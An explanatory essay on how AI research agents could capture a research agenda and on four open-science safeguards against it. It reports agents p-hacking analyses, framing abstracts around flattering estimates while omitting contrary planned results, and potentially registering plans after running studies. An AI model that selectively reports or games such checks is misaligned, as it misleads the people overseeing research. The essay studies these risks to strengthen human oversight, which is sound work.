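# Open-science safeguards against AI agents capturing a research agenda

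## Who decides what gets studied, and the four safeguards

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field or organisation works on and the share of effort each question gets. Until recently, people set the agenda, whether as grant committees, laboratory heads, doctoral supervisors or individual scientists following their curiosity. AI research agents, which are programs that use large language models to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, now do part of this work. They propose questions, run studies and write papers faster than anyone can read the results. They can end up choosing what gets studied without anyone deciding that they should.

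Open science, the movement to publish plans, data and failed studies as well as successes, developed its procedures to address related problems among human scientists. Three safeguards borrowed from it might help keep people in charge of what gets studied: preregistration by people, disclosure of every run, and replication by differently trained models. A fourth, having people choose research directions and change them on a schedule, comes from research funding. All four take some human time, which runs short when agents do the research.

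### From question to paper

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five studies in which a general-purpose coding agent did everything from choosing the question to revising the paper. In one, the instructions named no topic and only hinted at societal problems that open data could help with. The agent listed six recent technologies, looked for fields outside computer science where each might permit a judgment that nobody could make before, and wrote 15 candidate questions. It scored them on axes such as novelty and feasibility and sent its top five to a second model for criticism. After 33 minutes it settled on the question of how to distribute a limited number of training points so that a map made from satellite data recovers small wetlands. It then ran the experiments and had a draft after about six and a half hours of active work. A model from another developer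 re-ran the study and wrote a review in 31 minutes, and the agent revised the paper in another 42.

The results are passable science. AI reviewers who saw only the finished papers rated the five at or near the level of an academic workshop and found little novelty in them. Humans have not yet evaluated them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports a harder test of a different system, The AI Scientist. Its developers submitted generated manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold.

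### The decisions that make an agenda

Fujimura separates three decisions that earlier demonstrations did not distinguish: where to look (area selection), what to ask (question selection), and which results to show (output selection). The AI Scientist left area selection to its user, who named the subfield, and the developers of its second version picked the most promising paper to submit. In Fujimura's five runs, the human set the area in a sentence or two, the agent chose the question, and nobody selected outputs, because he reported every run. Even a sentence or two can strongly influence the agent's choice, though. During development, a version that dropped computer science as the field and added a hint about societal problems coincided with a near-complete change in what the agent proposed.

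Framing, meaning the choice of which result leads a paper's abstract, also becomes a way of setting the agenda when people have time to read only abstracts. The first draft of the wetland paper led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewing model could still reproduce the reported numbers. In the final version, the agent wrote that the gain did not transfer reliably between mapping projects. Someone who read only the first abstract would have had good reason to order more studies of the same kind, unlike someone who read only the final one.

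### What agenda capture means

Agenda capture is a lasting shift in the research agenda that the people responsible did not choose, towards work the agents favour or can do easily. "Favour" here means a regular tendency in what the agents produce, whatever its cause. If a team reads an agent's proposal, finds it convincing and moves half its effort there, this is not capture, because the team chose the change.

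Capture of a research agenda requires neither a false claim nor a bad intention. Error involves a false claim, which a careful reader of the paper can in principle find, and fraud also involves someone who knows the claim is false. Suppose an environment agency needs research on flood defences, but its agents deliver several hundred sound papers on mapping wetlands because wetland data are free and well documented. A reader who examined any one of these papers would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the papers are distributed over topics. A procedure that only makes individual papers more accurate would therefore not correct it.

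The closest existing use of the term is in *The Industrialization of Research*, where Jeannot (2026) describes political and industrial owners, rather than AI agents, capturing the scientific agenda. His case is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that puts AI agents at the centre of the research cycle and, by his account, leaves out climate science. He argues that questions outside such an infrastructure become slower to study, less visible and harder to fund, even without a conspiracy. The mechanism carries over to agents fairly well, but the remedy does not, because others can lobby or vote out the officials and companies behind the Genesis Mission, whereas an agenda that drifted with a model's habits may have no author. There is some evidence that such habits exist. For example, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that agents' ideas covered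 fewer of the next year's leading topics than human follow-on papers did.

The words "did not choose" make the definition hard to apply. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a question or merely accepted the one an AI had ranked first. They therefore ask for conditions that others can check: a named researcher answers for each question, endorses it for reasons he or she can state, and has real authority to reject the agent's proposal. This criterion is sensible for a researcher who answers for a dozen questions, but it is much less clear what it could mean for one who answers for a thousand.

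Heidari and Mohseni argue that the drift matters even if the agents choose well, including when an AI knows human values perfectly. They grant that scientists and funders already pick most questions with little input from the people affected. But they argue that a perfect forecast of an election would not replace the vote, because the outcome's authority comes from the citizens' deliberation. This may not persuade readers who care only about outcomes, but Heidari and Mohseni also make the more practical argument that people need a check on an AI's aims that does not depend on the AI. This second argument seems stronger until someone can confirm those aims independently. Neither argument makes human direction good in itself, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that it can be biased, slow and open to narrow interests.

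### Why it matters most in alignment research

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and AI agents already do some of it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. In five days and 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Wen and colleagues see this as a gain for human direction of research, because people can spend their hours on vaguer and riskier problems if agents take over the well-specified ones. That may happen, but problems with a score attached, where agents show progress every day, may also draw a growing share of money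 and attention.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which agents and human researchers gather evidence on whether the next generation of agents is safe. If the resulting assessment is good enough, the developer deploys that generation, which then helps assess its own successor. So a lopsided agenda in one round can shape the systems that do the research in the next. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the safety of a new model. If all ten rest on the same untested framework, they give far less assurance than ten independent papers would, even if none contains a mistake.

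In most sciences, later work eventually exposes neglected questions. In alignment, that might happen only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system, so people need to be able to stop one line of work and start another while the evidence is still coming in. Bowkis and colleagues count this steering, which includes judging whether the research is broad enough, among the tasks where people make systematic errors. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to support it.

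### Where the four safeguards come from

Preregistration is a dated, unalterable statement of a question or an analysis plan, made before the results exist. Medicine adopted it because a drug's sponsor could run several trials and publish only the flattering ones, or change the measure of success after seeing the data. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would consider a clinical trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Psychologists adopted the practice in the following decade to counter p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Most registrations in psychology fix the analysis, but for agent research, a register in which people enter the questions could leave the choice of questions to humans.

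Disclosing every run addresses the problem that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the file drawer in 1979. A run is one execution of a study or experiment by an agent, whether or not anyone reports the result. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals print the 5% of studies that reached statistical significance by chance, while the other 95% lie in drawers. Agents can produce many such unreported results with little effort. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, notes that coding agents make it quick and easy to search through alternative specifications of a statistical model, and that they add to the hidden choices researchers have always had. If every run is disclosed, nobody selects which outputs get reported. If the record includes rejected questions, people can also see what the agents considered and dropped.

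Replication means testing the same claim with a new implementation, new data or both. It is more demanding than re-computation, which means rerunning a study's code on its original data, as Fujimura's reviewing model did. The best-known case for replication is the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies, in which 36% of the replications found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the original studies. Human replicators differ in equipment, training and incentives, but copies of one model share the same blind spots, and Jeannot calls their agreement an echo. This is why there are calls for replicators from different model families, which come from different developers and share less of their training data and methods.

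The practice of choosing research directions and revising them on a schedule comes from research funding and is older than open science. American astronomers have ranked their priorities about once a decade since the 1960s, because no budget could pay for every telescope they wanted. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance, founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition, because researchers had often not studied what patients needed to know. With AI agents, people assign a set of directions, the agents work within them, and people revise the set on a fixed date. Of the four safeguards, only this one has much effect on area selection.

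### A thousand studies a week

Suppose an organisation's agents complete 1,000 studies a week and one team has 40 hours a week to oversee them. The team has 2.4 minutes per study, enough to read the title and abstract. If the organisation doubles the number of agents, the team has 1.2 minutes per study.

No published project has yet sustained 1,000 papers a week, but the gap is not large. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) counted 1,000 economics papers from the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project by 13 April 2026. A catalogue entry, *Project APE*, says the project began in 2026, which implies close to 70 papers a week at the least. Fujimura's agent took an average of about eleven and a half working hours per paper, including review and revision, so about 70 such agents running day and night would produce 1,000 papers a week.

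People review papers more slowly than AI agents can produce them. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that started from nine suggested topics and produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics. More than fifty volunteers wrote 282 reviews of these papers over about three weeks, but 26 papers still had no reviewer.

A safeguard scales well if the human time it requires stays fixed or grows slowly as the number of studies increases. Suppose it takes *F* hours a week regardless of output, plus *c* minutes for each study that a person handles. If people handle all *n* studies in a week, the safeguard takes *F* + *cn*/60 hours. Checking each of 1,000 studies for half an hour takes 500 hours, the work of more than twelve full-time people, and that time doubles when output doubles. A four-hour meeting about research directions takes four hours however many studies there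 are. This definition does not count computing resources, so a replication that uses a great deal of hardware but only ten minutes of a person's week scales well.

A safeguard can also fail while everyone keeps following it. The team could spend its 2.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 proposed studies and approve them all unchanged. The register would be complete, but the agents would study exactly what they would have studied without it. Here, "collapse" means that people still formally follow a safeguard but it no longer affects what gets studied. Activity is poor evidence that a check hasn't collapsed. The critic model in Fujimura's runs raised between 21 and 26 points each time. In every run, its points changed how the agent compared or measured things, but they never changed which question the agent chose.

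## How an agenda can shift without any false finding

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat set off most heart attacks, so many doctors expected the drugs to prevent attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured whether patients died, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and it slowly became the field's default. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the odds of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of patients, if not hundreds of thousands.

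*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that companies selling drugs for irregular heartbeats did not need to corrupt anyone. The researcher Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. Companies mostly just did not fund researchers whose methods they disliked, and they cancelled Winkle's contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects. The researchers they kept published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their studies correctly found that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but too few studies tested whether patients lived longer.

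### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to check that selection alone could bias a field. In it, twenty researchers compare a drug that succeeds in 45% of cases with no treatment, which succeeds in 50%. Each round has four steps.

1. Each researcher tries whichever option he or she believes is better, between 50 and 100 times, and then updates that belief by Bayes's rule, using these results and those of colleagues.
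2. Researchers judge success by different methods. The drug's success rate under researcher *i*'s method, *pᵢ*, is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on 45%, so some methods make the drug look better than it is.
3. A company funds every researcher whose *pᵢ* is above 48%. The money pays for *F* extra trials a round.
4. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. A newcomer copies a colleague's method, and the chance of copying any one colleague is proportional to the number of trials that colleague runs.

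No simulated researcher changes a method or a belief because of the money. Suppose each of the twenty researchers runs 75 trials a round, and five of them use a method above the company's threshold. These five run a quarter of all trials. If the company funds another 100 trials for each of them, they run 875 out of 2,000, or 44%, and a newcomer has roughly a 44% chance of learning the favoured method. Newcomers who learn it also qualify for funding. Once ten researchers use it, they run 70% of the trials.

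In the simulations, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding strengthened this effect. Variety of method usually protects a field from error, but here it gave the company different methods to select from. When all the researchers used the same method, the funding had no such effect.

Holman and Bruner found that independent public funding compromised the community further when it was awarded on merit, as measured by productivity. Suppose two researchers can each run 60 trials unaided, and a public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75. If the company has already paid for 20 extra trials for one of them, that researcher reaches 80 and gets public money too, while the other gets nothing. The agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

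A contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* presents the model as a counterexample to the claim that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. One counterexample can refute a general claim, but a simulation of twenty people cannot measure how often the mechanism operates in real fields. The company in the model also knows each researcher's true success rate, which a real funder would have to guess from past results.

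Selection can work on topics as well as methods. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher who convincingly established that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, and the industry valued it because evidence of other causes of lung cancer helped to obscure the role of cigarettes.

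AI agents can shift a research agenda without anyone wanting a particular answer. Suppose an organisation gives agents equal computing time for wetland mapping and flood defences, and they finish three wetland studies for every flood study. If the organisation then divides each month's computing time in proportion to the previous month's output, wetlands get 75% in the second month, 90% in the third and 96% in the fourth. Every one of these studies could be sound. Holman and Bruner did not simulate this case, and a manager who looked at the totals would notice the shift. But rewarding output is a common way to run a research budget.

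### Choosing which true results people see

Weatherall and colleagues model a distortion that needs no funding. Scientists test a new treatment against an old one that works half the time. The new one works 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%. Policy makers do no research but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every result and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

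Suppose ten scientists each try the new treatment ten times and record 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 successes, which makes 55 out of 100. (These scores are invented, but typical.) A policy maker starts out 25% confident that the treatment is the better one, which means odds of 1 to 3. Bayes's rule then gives:

new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

A policy maker who hears all ten results sees ten more successes than failures and becomes 71% confident. If the propagandist repeats the three worst results and the policy maker counts them again, confidence drops to 33%. If the policy maker instead hears from only two scientists, those with 6 and 5 successes, and gets the same three results from the propagandist, confidence is 9%. Every reported number is true, and the policy maker has reasoned correctly from each one.

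In the full simulations, policy makers often became nearly certain of the wrong answer while every scientist reached the right one. Counting results twice strengthened the effect, but the effect remained when Weatherall and colleagues ruled out double counting. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the treatments differed more, and when each study was larger. They did worse when scientists split a fixed number of trials into many small studies, because small studies give misleading results more often.

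One result is that if policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, adding more scientists does not help them and often makes their beliefs worse, because they read no more than before while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. The team with 40 hours a week is in the same position when its agents double their output.

Selecting which results to report can shift an agenda whether or not anyone intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but for many settings of the model they moved much more slowly than those who saw two results picked at random. Similarly, if an agent writes a weekly digest of other agents' work and gives one encouraging example from each line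 of research, every line will look about equally promising, however many failures it has had.

The analogy is limited because Weatherall and colleagues study a question with a right answer, while there may be no right answer to how much effort wetlands deserve. It still applies in that people fund the directions they believe are promising, and their beliefs depend on the sample they see.

### Formal and real authority

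A supervisor who must approve every study may still not control the research agenda. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the information. Top executives, for example, often approve whatever projects their divisions propose.

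In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who knows the options picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* measures how well their interests agree. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Leaving aside the effort of finding out, her expected benefit is:

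*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose a supervisor can properly examine 5% of decisions, an agent has the relevant information 90% of the time, and *α* is 0.6. Then the supervisor decides 5% of the questions and the agent about 86%. Her expected benefit is 0.56*B*, compared with 0.05*B* if she refused everything she had not examined. So she is right to approve proposals she has not checked, and she will not feel that she is losing control.

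Any single approval shifts the researcher's agenda only a little. Over many approvals the shifts add up, because the agent's choices tend to differ from hers in the same direction each time. If they differed at random, the agenda would stay roughly where she wanted it.

Aghion and Tirole also note that subordinates put less effort into proposals that a superior is likely to overrule, which gives the superior a reason to leave them alone. This reason seems weak for AI agents, which have no obvious counterpart to discouragement. A supervisor with enough time could therefore check more of the agents' proposals without reducing their effort.

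An approval step gives a supervisor even less control if the agent also writes the account of the options. Fujimura's agent scored its own candidate questions and checked them against six conditions, but nothing enforced the checks. One condition was that the study required a recently developed technology. In the run on temperature forecasts, the agent recorded that people could have studied the mathematical question before 2024, but kept it anyway. In another run, it dropped its second-highest-scoring candidate, on whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not access the software's model. Both decisions are defensible, but a supervisor who saw only the winning question and its scores could hardly have overruled either. Heidari and Mohseni ask that people keep real authority to reject proposals, which therefore also requires an independent source of information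 about the options.

### What an agent chose when one or two sentences changed

The models above concern people, whereas Fujimura's records show what an AI agent did as he revised its instructions over 13 development runs. The table gives the wording that set the research area, along with the subjects of the candidate questions that followed.

| What the instructions said about the area | Model | Candidate questions |
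|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcomed and scored | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents |
| The same | GPT-6 | 8 of 11 about tools for AI agents |
| Computer science, written for future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19, then 15 of 18, about AI behaviour or research practice |
| Computer science, written for researchers and practitioners | gpt-6.1-sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems, none about AI |
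| No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | gpt-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems |
| The same hint, starting from recent technologies | gpt-6.1-sol | 15 of 17 about societal problems |
| The same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 of 15 about societal problems |

When the wording about the area stayed the same, the topics could too. One run repeated seven of the previous run's candidates, although the agent could not see that run. When the next version switched to societal problems, the chosen study moved from computer caches to persistent chemicals in drinking water. Fujimura describes this as a change of area rather than an increase in freedom.

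Some choices had no apparent basis in the stated area. In one computer science run, seven of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing time, and Fujimura thinks it derived topics from these working conditions. An organisation may not expect such limits to affect its research priorities.

These are observations, not a controlled experiment. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions between versions, sometimes changed the model as well, and sorted the candidates into subjects himself. While the instructions named future AI agents as readers, candidates about AI or research practice fell from 15 of 18 to 4 of 15 when the model changed from Claude Opus 5.5 to gpt-6.1-sol. They fell from four to none when he later changed the readers. The model may have mattered more for that shift than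 the sentence about readers. The move to societal problems is stronger evidence because the model and its environment stayed the same, but Fujimura removed the old field and added the hint in one step, so their effects can't be separated.

### Five runs and one kind of data

For the five reported runs, Fujimura froze the instructions, including the hint about societal problems. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions, and by his count all concerned society or the environment. They covered nine fields, from disasters and water (14 questions) to cultural heritage (3), and none concerned AI.

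The chosen studies varied much less. Four of the five used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from satellite images to summarise each patch of ground over a year. These studies covered changes in tree cover, Swiss crop diversity, mapping small wetlands, and matching wetlands with similar water levels through the year. The two wetland studies also relied on the same US wetland inventory. The fifth study used weather forecasts. The agent could not see its other runs, yet one set of embeddings, AlphaEarth, and one weather model appeared on its list of promising technologies all five times.

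Much of the narrowing seems to have happened when the agent selected a question. Its instructions limited any one technology to a third of its main candidates. If it kept to that limit and picked at random, satellite embeddings would appear in four or more of five studies less than 5% of the time. But it looked for questions that it could answer with public data and check against public records, and satellite embeddings met both conditions. A person who read only the candidate lists would have seen a broad programme of research.

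Fujimura attributes the convergence partly to this procedure and partly to the model, but he cannot separate their effects with these runs. Five runs with one research model are a small sample. He decided to count the first run, a pilot, only after seeing three later results, and he reports this as a departure from his plan. Only AI models have rated the papers, and in 19 of 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

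Fujimura asked for research on societal problems and mostly got research on land seen from space. This is not yet agenda capture, because five papers are not a lasting shift and he set out to see what the agent would choose. But an organisation that ran the same instructions a thousand times could get the same imbalance in its whole agenda.

### Open data, measurable outcomes and familiar methods

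An agent without special access can finish a study only if the data are open. Fujimura's agent discarded candidates because a forecast archive required approval or a developer restricted access to a model. Each decision is sensible on its own, but over many studies such decisions shift effort away from questions whose data are held by hospitals, companies or poorly funded archives, and towards places that are already well mapped.

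An agenda can also shift toward outcomes that are easy to measure. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and come to treat everything else as unimportant. Their example is the search for solid materials that could carry charge inside a battery. A program can generate candidate materials to meet a target that a scientist specifies, such as high conductivity, but it takes separate judgment to decide whether conductivity is the right target or whether factories could make the material. No single quantity that is easy to compute covers everything a working battery needs. The heart drug researchers had a similar problem, since irregular heartbeats were much easier to count than years of life.

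Agents also tend towards familiar methods. Language models learn from published papers, which rarely describe failed attempts or the practical knowledge of a laboratory. Bisht and colleagues argue that developers then reinforce the consensus by training models on human preferences. They expect models working on the battery problem to favour well-known families of materials. The 12 models they tested proposed similar hypotheses. A familiar method is often the best one, so this tendency can improve individual studies even as it narrows the field.

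Bisht and colleagues call the combined effect technology push, where researchers ask what they can do with a tool, rather than demand pull, where they ask what people need and build accordingly. They claim in a position paper that AI in science is almost entirely technology push, but this is an impression. Fujimura's procedure is a clear example of technology push, however, because it starts from recent technologies.

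### Whether AI use narrows the topics of science

The broadest evidence comes from scientists' own use of AI tools. Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists collectively studied by 4.63% and reduced scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. Work that used AI moved towards the areas with the most data. Hao and colleagues conclude that the tools appear to automate established fields more than they open new ones.

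Individual scientists still had good reasons to use AI. Bisht and colleagues report from the published version that scientists who used it produced 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations. If a quarter of a field's researchers adopted AI and published three times as much as the rest, they would write half of its papers. In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers copy the most productive researchers. If real newcomers do something similar, the productivity gap could spread the narrower choice of topics even if funders did nothing to encourage it.

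The 4.63% reduction is modest, and AI may not have caused all of it. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and data-rich fields may attract both AI and more researchers. The study dates from 2024, so it mostly describes people who used AI as an instrument and still chose their own questions. Agents that choose the questions could narrow science more, because a few models would make decisions that thousands of scientists now make separately. They could also narrow it less if people told them to work on neglected topics, since agents can take up an unfashionable question without risking a career. Agents' ideas have been found to cover fewer emerging topics than human follow-on papers, which suggests more narrowing, but this evidence concerns proposed ideas and not the output of whole fields.

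### Agents and the owners of the infrastructure

After AI agents arrive, a research agenda can also shift because of the priorities of the institutions that own the computers, data and models. Jeannot notes that the US Department of Energy wants its Genesis Mission to double scientific productivity within ten years, and that competition with China shapes its aims. He also notes that hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, which puts owners under pressure to use it intensively. That pressure favours research that can keep a large computer busy, whichever model runs on it.

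Holman and Bruner describe industrial selection as capture by an institution, in which a company knows what it wants and pays for it. Agenda capture by agents has no such beneficiary, but the two can reinforce each other. An organisation that rewards the number of finished studies will expand whatever topic its agents finish fastest, even if nobody there cares about it.

One way to tell these causes apart is to change one thing at a time. If an organisation replaces the model but keeps the instructions and budget rules, and the topics change, the old pattern came at least partly from the model. If the topics stay the same across models, the instructions, the available data or the owner's priorities are more likely causes. Fujimura's development runs give a small example. Given the same hint about societal problems, both models wrote almost entirely about society, but 14 of the 15 candidates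 from Claude Opus 5.5 used Japanese institutions and data, and none of those from gpt-6.1-sol did. The general area apparently came from the person who wrote the instructions, while the focus on Japan came from the model.

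## Registering the analysis before the results exist

An agent that reports only its most flattering analyses can steer a research agenda towards them, and preregistering the analysis makes this harder. Preregistration developed in fields where results took months and cost a lot of money. Agents can produce results in minutes, so a filing date no longer shows that the plan was written before the results existed.

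### What an analysis plan fixes

Suppose an agent wants to test whether a new way of placing training points helps a satellite map find small wetlands. Its analysis plan would fix five things:

- The hypothesis: the new placement finds more wetlands than random placement.
- The measure: the share of wetlands under one hectare that the map recovers.
- The exclusions: the agent leaves out regions with fewer than 50 recorded wetlands.
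- The test: a comparison of the two placements within each region, with a significance threshold of 5%.
- The stopping rule: the agent tests 40 regions and adds no more.

Each choice has reasonable alternatives. The agent could count wetlands under two hectares, keep the sparse regions, or add ten regions if the first 40 gave an unclear answer. When there is no real effect, a test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time, but only if the agent planned a single analysis. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a psychologist who tried alternatives for a handful of such choices, and the chance of a false positive rose from 5% to over 60%.

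A plan protects against this only if its author doesn't know the results. Before a drug trial enrolls patients, nobody can know them. When the data already exist, the register shows when someone filed the plan, but not what they had already tried. A vague plan also protects very little. If it specifies only that the agent will compare the two placements, the agent can still choose any of the alternatives above.

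### The record among human researchers

The clearest evidence comes from registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone runs it. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps ones that people already doubted. Even so, psychologists' first hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time.

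Medical trials showed a similar drop in positive results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became mandatory, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, only two did. Trials also changed in other ways over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

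Ordinary preregistration, where no journal commits to publishing the result, has a weaker record. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans and found that only two followed them exactly. The original researchers disclosed every deviation in one study and none in nine. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz's review of this evidence, also cites Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, who found that about half of preregistered psychology experiments omitted at least one planned hypothesis.

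These omissions get past reviewers because few of them check the registration. *RegCheck* (2026), which presents software for comparing registrations with papers, cites evidence that very few editors and reviewers consult registrations, and describes the comparison as slow and laborious. A language model could do part of this work.

Economics provides the most direct test of whether plans reduce p-hacking. Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. P-hacking should leave an unusual number of results just past the threshold for significance. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to this pattern, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. This fits the psychology evidence. Many registrations say too little to constrain the analysis, but detailed ones do seem to reduce p-hacking.

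Lakens argues that it is too early to judge preregistration by its results, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. That is a fair point about preregistration when it is done well, but an organisation deciding whether to rely on it has to consider how people use it in practice, and that record is mixed.

### P-hacking before registration

Maziarz argues that even a perfect plan would not solve the problem. He reasons that journals reward results that differ from what they have already published, and that results often depend on small, defensible choices of design and analysis. A researcher who knows the field can therefore choose a design likely to give a publishable answer, register it, and follow the plan exactly. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking".

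One of his examples is the choice of placebo. Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients who get the drug may guess they have it and report feeling better. The drug would probably look less effective against a placebo that also dries the mouth than against a sugar pill. Either trial could have an honest, complete plan, and a sponsor who understood the difference could register the one with the sugar pill.

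The second premise has good support. Maziarz cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse one kind of brain-imaging experiment. Maziarz also cites a 2024 analysis in which Felix Holzmeister and colleagues pooled 19 studies of how results vary in social science. They found that differences in research design changed the results about as much as differences in analysis did, and much more than differences between the populations studied.

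Maziarz's argument is mainly about whole fields, where results can conflict even if no team does anything wrong. If twenty teams test a treatment that does nothing, one of them should find a significant effect by chance, and when the teams also choose different designs, the literature will contain even more conflicting results. A public register shows how many studies people planned, but Maziarz argues that this count doesn't help enough, because the designs differ and nobody knows which one to believe.

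Critics also object to registration on other grounds. Aba Szollosi and colleagues hold that a result is credible when a good theory explains it, whether or not anyone registered the test. Mark Rubin thinks researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways. Lakens defends registration more modestly, as a way to let readers judge how easily a test could have failed. He also defends some departures from plans, such as when the data violate an assumption of the registered test. These positions are all compatible with requiring a plan and treating it as one piece of evidence among several.

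Pre-hacking seems more worrying with agents because one organisation's agents can try out twenty designs in an afternoon, which would take a whole field of human scientists. If the organisation rewards positive results, its agents could come to register the designs that usually produce them, even though every study would still match its registered plan.

### When an agent can run the study first

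An agent can easily defeat an ordinary register by running the analysis first and filing a plan for the version that worked, or by filing many plans and reporting only the one that succeeded. Humans can do the same, but a trial run usually requires them to recruit more people or wait for more data.

John Horton and colleagues, who use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, concluded that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026) disagrees in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, arguing that registration now has to discourage researchers from trying one version of an experiment after another, as cost used to. She points out that medical researchers register reviews of published studies, even though anyone can reanalyse those studies for almost nothing.

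Vaccaro's test for anchoring in language models shows how much room researchers have for choice. Anchoring is the human tendency for a number seen beforehand to pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a typical answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different developers and reported that anchoring was robust across all of them.

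Researchers using her template for registering such experiments specify the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, and rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. They also specify the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and label each analysis as a test of a prior hypothesis or as exploration. If they plan to adapt the experiment as it runs, they register the rule for doing so, such as giving the model more context if its accuracy falls below 20%.

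The most important registration field for agents is the history of pilot tests: how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but a reader should trust a result from the fifteenth less than one from a first attempt. Researchers supply this history themselves, and Vaccaro concedes that dishonest ones can lie, but argues that a record makes lying riskier. That risk may deter a person with a reputation to lose, but it isn't clear what would deter an agent.

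Vaccaro also suggests registering the whole set of versions, with a rule for combining them. This partly answers Maziarz, who lists such analyses among the alternatives to relying on registration. Running 2,430 versions of an experiment with people would take a laboratory years. Agents make it feasible to run them all and report the full spread of results, but someone must still decide which versions belong in the set.

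Agents' own plans are harder to trust because only some agents resist p-hacking, and only some of the time. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. It proposes estimating how strongly an agent tends to select results and correcting the reported p-value accordingly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), stating a prior belief moved agents' analyses towards that belief, even without an instruction to get a particular answer. Many of the final reports passed a review of their methods.

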